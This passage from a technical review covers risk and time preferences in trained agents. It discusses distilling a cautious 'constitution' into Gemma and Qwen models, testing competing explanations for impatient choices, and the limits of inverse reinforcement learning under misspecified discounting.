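Researchers wrote this character as a "constitution", a list of first-person statements about the model's attitude to risk and resources. A frozen copy of the model, with the constitution in its prompt, acted as the teacher. The student, which did not see the constitution, wrote responses to 960 open-ended situations involving uncertainty. Training then adjusted the student to favor words to which the teacher gave a high probability. Like RL, this method, called on-policy distillation, trains the model on its own outputs. But the training signal came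 entirely from the teacher, and no choice earned a payoff, so the experiment does not show what reward from an environment would do.

Dhoot and colleagues tested the students on multiple-choice gambles, a format excluded from their training. The experiment used two model sizes from each of two families, Gemma and Qwen. The Gemma students came close to matching their teachers. The Qwen students improved much less, although the Qwen teachers followed the constitution as well as the Gemma teachers did. In Gemma, the trait carried over strongly from money to hours of computing time, and more weakly to lives saved and to money for another user.

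The researchers also changed the form of the decision, for example by putting it inside a longer piece of work or requiring the model to act through a software tool. In these tests, the best Qwen students made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on the multiple-choice format. For Gemma, training on that format worked as well or better. How well the trait generalised therefore depended on the model family and the kind of change.

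Caution was also easier to learn than the intended degree of caution. The larger Gemma student was too cautious on every question designed to test for that degree. The intended risk aversion itself becomes extreme at high stakes. One test question offers an 86 per cent chance of $28,000 or a 78 per cent chance of $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 otherwise in both cases. The intended answer is the first option, although its average payoff is about $14,000 and the second's is about $679,000, because at this scale the formula gives almost all its weight to the chance of the loss.

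After training, all four models were more likely to prefer smaller, immediate rewards on a separate set of questions. This was the largest consistent change outside the intended trait. It suggests that training one decision bias can produce another, although these are stated preferences, with the same weaknesses as the time-preference questionnaires for language models. The constitution may be partly responsible. One version included a preference for modest, reliable pay over a gamble on much more, and a small reward now can look like the reliable option. Asking the same questions with the later reward guaranteed would help separate impatience from caution about the future.

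## Predicting a trained agent and inferring its preferences

An agent that takes a small reward now over a larger one later may discount delayed rewards, or it may treat the later reward as uncertain. Both causes produce the same choice, but they imply different behaviour once the later reward is guaranteed. An experimenter therefore needs to know why a trained agent makes its choices to predict what it will do in a new situation.

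### Six explanations for one choice

Suppose an agent takes 10 units now instead of waiting three steps for a reward that averages 15. The later reward is 0 or 30 with equal chance. At least six things could explain the choice:

- The agent has a low γ. Below about 0.87, 15 units three steps away are worth less than 10 now.
- It discounts hyperbolically, with k above 1/6.
- It expects the episode to end early. If training episodes had more than about a 13 per cent chance of ending at each step, taking the 10 earned more on average.
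- It had a short training horizon. Most training episodes stopped within two steps of this choice, so it seldom collected the later reward.
- It is averse to risk. If it valued each reward at its square root, the 10 would be worth 3.16 and the gamble 2.74.
- It has a greedy habit of taking any reward within reach, perhaps because the later reward was 0 the first few times it waited.

An experimenter can distinguish between these explanations by changing one feature of the set-up at a time. The table shows which reward the agent should then choose under each explanation.

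| Explanation | Six steps added to both delays | Retrained without random endings | Ten more steps guaranteed | Later reward always 15 | Retrained with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low γ | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Hyperbolic discount in the objective | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Expected termination, at a constant rate | 10 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Short training horizon | No clear preference | 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
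| Risk aversion | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Greedy habit | No clear preference | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Adding six steps makes a hyperbolic discounter switch to the larger, later reward whatever its k, because 15/(1 + 9k) is always more than 10/(1 + 6k). An agent that faced an unknown hazard rate in training may also switch, since surviving the six steps would be evidence that the hazard rate is low. Retraining the agent without random endings would distinguish between these two explanations.

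The guarantee works only if the agent has learned what the guarantee means. A language model can read a sentence about it, but a game-playing agent would need to have trained with a visible clock. The experimenter should also retrain copies of the agent, because retraining the original would change the agent she wants to understand. The last row assumes that the greedy agent seldom explores, since with enough exploration, retraining could teach it to wait.

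Causes can also combine. An agent with γ = 0.95 that expects a 10 per cent chance of termination at each step values the later reward at 9.4 units, so it takes the earlier reward of 10. Without the risk of termination it would value the later reward at 12.9, and without discounting at 10.9. Removing either cause would make it wait, so an experimenter who tested only one would wrongly conclude that it was the sole cause.

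### Working backwards from choices to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a method for finding a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour as a whole. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace the method to work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, and compare it with a branch of econometrics that infers people's preferences from sequences of choices. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh time, distance, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

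An IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model, which specifies the policy that an agent would have under each possible reward function. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, where the probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to

e^(β·Q(s,a))

Here β sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher Q-values. If β = 1 and the agent picks one of two actions 73 per cent of the time, that action's Q-value must be 1 unit higher than the other's. Researchers have to estimate people's choice probabilities from repeated choices, but they can often read an agent's directly, because a neural-network policy usually outputs them.

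Even exact probabilities leave the reward uncertain. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is called potential shaping. The agent gains γ·Φ(s′) on entering a state and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later, when the discount factor reduces the loss to γ·Φ(s′). The two cancel, so an exponential discounter with that γ ranks all policies as before and behaves the same way. The ambiguity is harmless as long as whoever uses the inferred reward uses the same γ.

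### Two rewards that explain the same gym visits

Skalse and Abate extend this analysis to agents that discount non-exponentially. They define Boltzmann versions of the naive and sophisticated agents, using each agent's own Q-values in the formula. For each type, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when replacing one with the other changes the Q-values of all actions in any given state by the same amount.

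This matters in their gym example, where a naive agent buys a membership and then goes home. The table compares the original rewards with an alternative set that fits the behaviour equally well.

| | Original rewards | Alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 |
| Naive agent's value for buying, at the start | 1 | 1 |
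| Naive agent's value for exercising, after buying | −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted total for buying and exercising | 13 | 0 |
| Undiscounted total for buying and going home | −1 | 1 |

With β = 1, the agent buys a membership 73 per cent of the time under either set of rewards, and exercises 27 per cent of the time once it has bought one. Under the original rewards, it would benefit from exercise, but the immediate penalty usually deters it. Under the alternative, it likes owning a membership and gets nothing from exercise. An observer could not tell the two cases apart from any amount of data from this gym, even knowing that the agent was naive and had k = 1. But the best undiscounted plan after buying is to exercise under the original rewards and to go home under the alternative.

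Skalse and Abate prove that the problem arises in any environment where episodes must end and the agent's actions affect which states it reaches. Unless the agent's weight on the next step equals γ, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy for an exponential discounter with that γ. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 gives the next step a weight of 0.5, so this result covers every γ except 0.5. At γ = 0.5 the problem still arises in some environments, because the weights differ at longer delays.

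The usual remedy is to add an assumption. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that researchers can fix the reward of one reference action in each state. This guarantees a single answer, but that answer may be wrong. In the gym example, setting the rewards for going home and for enjoying the benefits to 0 would select the alternative rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a trend in which some researchers instead look for the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour.

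Observing the agent in a second environment can narrow the set. If the benefits arrived with the effort, exercise would be worth 14 under the original rewards and −1 under the alternative. Such experiments are much easier to run on a trained agent than on a person.

### Assuming the wrong discount function

An observer who assumed exponential discounting would misread the gym agent whichever γ she chose. Because the agent usually goes home after buying a membership, she would conclude that owning one leads to nothing it values. But the agent still prefers buying to going home by 1 unit, so she would have to infer that buying is worth 1 in itself, when it costs 1. An assistant program that acted on her estimate would buy the membership and skip the exercise. If she already knew the fee, no exponential model would fit the agent's behavior, and she would learn that her assumption was wrong.

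Using the right formula with a slightly wrong γ can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that any error in γ, however small, can produce an inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one. They call such rewards nearly orthogonal, or almost unrelated, though by their formula fully orthogonal rewards would be 0.71 apart. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already shown that a wrong γ can change which policies are optimal, but not how large the error could be.

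Potential shaping explains the result. If the agent's γ is 0.99 and the observer assumes 0.98, the added terms no longer cancel, and each visit to a state s leaves a remainder of 0.01·Φ(s). If Φ(s) is 10,000, the observer's calculation includes a spurious reward of 100 for reaching that state, which could easily outweigh the real rewards.

Knowing something about the rewards makes this worst case less likely. Suppose the observer knows that each path has a single reward at its end, and infers the reward's size from the agent's value for the path. With the same error in γ, she would estimate a reward of 15 at about 15.5 if it were three steps away, but her estimate would be nearly three times too high if it were 100 steps away.

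A wrong β does much less harm than a wrong γ, because it only rescales the inferred reward. A wrong model of how actions change the environment can do as much harm as a wrong γ. Skalse and Abate leave open whether an equivalent result holds for errors in a hyperbolic discount function.

The observer also can't simply infer the bias and the reward together. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to recover both from a single set of behaviour. Knowing a trained agent's rewards and γ helps, though its finished policy may not match them. If the agent is still learning, its early choices may also reflect ignorance rather than preference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses this problem and notes that earlier methods for handling human error assume a fixed policy.

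### Simulated demonstrators at TU Delft

A small simulation illustrates how IRL can infer a preference from behaviour caused by impatience. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior*, Zatezalo (2023) used a six-by-six grid with a small, a medium and a big reward, each of which ended the run. Simulated demonstrators moved towards these rewards, with a 20 per cent chance of a random action at each step. Zatezalo then inferred rewards from their paths using maximum-entropy IRL, which looks for rewards that would lead an agent to visit each place as often as the demonstrators did, while assuming as little else as possible.

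An exponential demonstrator with γ = 0.9 reached the medium reward in 73 per cent of runs, the small one in 18 per cent and the big one in 9 per cent. With γ = 0.995, it reached the big reward in 46 per cent. Zatezalo then generated new paths from the inferred rewards. Averaged across discount factors, about 76 per cent of these paths ended at the medium reward and 24 per cent at the small one. They reached the big reward only when the demonstrator's γ was above 0.95. The inferred rewards mostly represented the demonstrator's impatience as a preference for the medium reward.

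Zatezalo then compared these paths with paths generated from the unbiased demonstrator's inferred rewards.

| Demonstrator | Range tested | Highest similarity | Lowest reported similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ from 0.2 to 0.9 | 44.7%, at γ = 0.9 | 20.7%, at γ = 0.7 and 0.8 |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | k from 0.02 to 0.2 | 42.6%, at k = 0.02 | 30.6%, at k = 0.2 |
| Naive hyperbolic | k from 0.02 to 0.2 | 39%, at k = 0.02 | 24.7%, at k = 0.1 |

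Zatezalo concludes that all the biases impaired reward learning, and that the naive bias impaired it more than the sophisticated one. The similarity scores are weak evidence for either claim. The measure counted two points as close even if they were more than two squares apart, which is loose for such a small grid. Two sets of paths from the unbiased demonstrator would also differ because of the random moves, but Zatezalo gives no score for that comparison.

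The hyperbolic and exponential scores are not directly comparable either, because a reward ten steps away keeps 83 per cent of its weight with k = 0.02 but 35 per cent with γ = 0.9. Zatezalo also cautions that the naive and sophisticated agents may not reproduce those behaviours accurately, because there was not enough time to adapt the standard implementation to the grid.

### When an exponential model of a hyperbolic person works better

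An inaccurate model of a person can be better than an accurate one for deciding when to help them. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) studied a program that helps a simulated person reach a distant goal, such as completing physical therapy, instead of a nearby distraction. At each step, the program can send a nudge that temporarily makes the person more patient. The person discounts hyperbolically, but the program may use an exponential model to predict their behavior.

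They propose an exponential model with

γ = 1/(1 + k)

This gives the same weight as the hyperbola after one step and a lower weight at every longer delay, so the model never overestimates the person's patience. If the person would choose the distraction, the program predicts this and sends a nudge.

The drawback is that the program makes some unnecessary nudges. With k = 1, the person prefers 15 units after 13 steps to 10 after 11, but a program that uses γ = 0.5 predicts the opposite and nudges unnecessarily. The older approximation, γ = e^(−k), uses the average hazard rate in Sozou's derivation. This value of γ is always lower, so it causes more unnecessary nudges. The proof that the program never misses a necessary nudge assumes that the program has an accurate model of the environment, that moves have certain outcomes and no penalty along the way, and that the program treats every nudge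 as fully effective.

Moore and colleagues then relaxed several of these assumptions in 1,000 random environments with 8 to 20 states. The program received a reward of 1 when the person reached the goal and −1 when the person reached the distraction. Each nudge reduced the reward by 0.1 according to the main text, or by 0.2 according to the appendix. The program was given the person's k but had to learn how actions changed the environment.

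Under these conditions, the exponential model with γ = 1/(1 + k) earned more than the hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic model predicted the person's values more accurately, but its remaining errors led the program to miss more necessary nudges. When the experimenters supplied the true environment, the hyperbolic model performed as well as a program with complete information about the person and the environment, so its weakness was sensitivity to errors in what the program had learned.

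This sensitivity probably comes from how the program calculates hyperbolic values. It averages over many exponential discounters, including very patient ones whose values depend on events many steps away, which a new program can't predict well. Using up to 2,000 discounters instead of 500 did not solve the problem. A model with a low γ depends mainly on the next few steps, and when it errs, it tends to nudge unnecessarily. An unnecessary nudge loses only 0.1 or 0.2, while a missed one can turn a gain of 1 into a loss of 1. Nudging at every step was still not a good strategy, because about 80 per cent of the nudges were unnecessary.

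The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discount function. The program with the exponential model assumed that nudges were as effective as possible, while the one with the hyperbolic model used their true, often weaker, effect. That assumption alone would lead a program to send more nudges and miss fewer necessary ones. A hyperbolic model with the same assumption would be a fairer comparison.

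The lesson applies to trained agents when an overseer must decide quickly whether to intervene, does not yet know the environment, and loses more by missing a problem than by interfering unnecessarily. It applies less well in a simulator, where the experimenter knows the environment and the hyperbolic model is no longer at a disadvantage. The experimenter would also have to measure the agent's k, if it has a stable one, because Moore and colleagues gave their program the correct value. Their simulated people did not re-plan, so the study did not test predictions of preference reversals. A model can also time nudges well and still be wrong about what an agent values. For example, an exponential model might work well for a program that encourages gym visits but lead an observer to infer that the agent enjoys paying the fee.

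### Choosing a model of a trained agent

Rawat and Rust distinguish structural models, which infer preferences and then calculate what someone would do, from reduced-form models, which summarise past behaviour. Structural models are most useful for changes without precedent. For example, Denmark's tax on new cars had hardly varied, so researchers could not predict from past behaviour alone how buyers would respond to a lower one. They estimated car owners' preferences and simulated the change. A reduced-form model can be enough if similar changes have happened before.

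The simplest structural model of a trained agent assumes that the agent maximises the score the experimenter judges it by, such as total undiscounted reward. The model should predict well when the agent was trained for long enough, on nearly the same objective and in similar situations. It needs no data on the agent's behaviour, so it is a reasonable starting point and a good way to detect biases.

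If the training objective differs from that score, a better model assumes the agent is optimal for what it was trained on. Such a model accounted for most of the overstaying by DeepMind's foragers. Such models must include the training environment as well as the reward formula, because a high risk of termination during training can also make an agent impatient.

A heuristic model describes the agent by a rule, such as "take the nearest reward" or "repeat the most common action". It should predict best when training was short, the agent explored too little, or the test is unlike anything in training. For example, the small Gemma model copied the most frequent button, a habit that neither its goal nor its training objective would have predicted. However, the rule may fail when the cues change, and it is little help in predicting what the agent would do instead.

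Two choices can separate the three models for an agent trained with γ = 0.8. In the first, the agent can take 10 units now or wait three steps for a certain 15. It should wait if it maximises undiscounted reward, but take the 10 if it is optimal for its training objective or follows a take-the-nearest rule. In the second, the 15 is only one step away, so its discounted value is 12. An agent that maximises either discounted or undiscounted reward should then wait, while one that follows the nearest-reward rule should still take the 10.

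Predicting the same agent may require different models in different situations. Training corrects mistakes mainly in the states the agent visits often, so its choices may be close to optimal in those states and follow a crude habit in rare ones. An experimenter can test for this by fitting each model to one set of choices and comparing its predictions on another, scoring common and rare states separately. Any further training may remove an old habit or create a new one, so she should repeat the comparison afterward.
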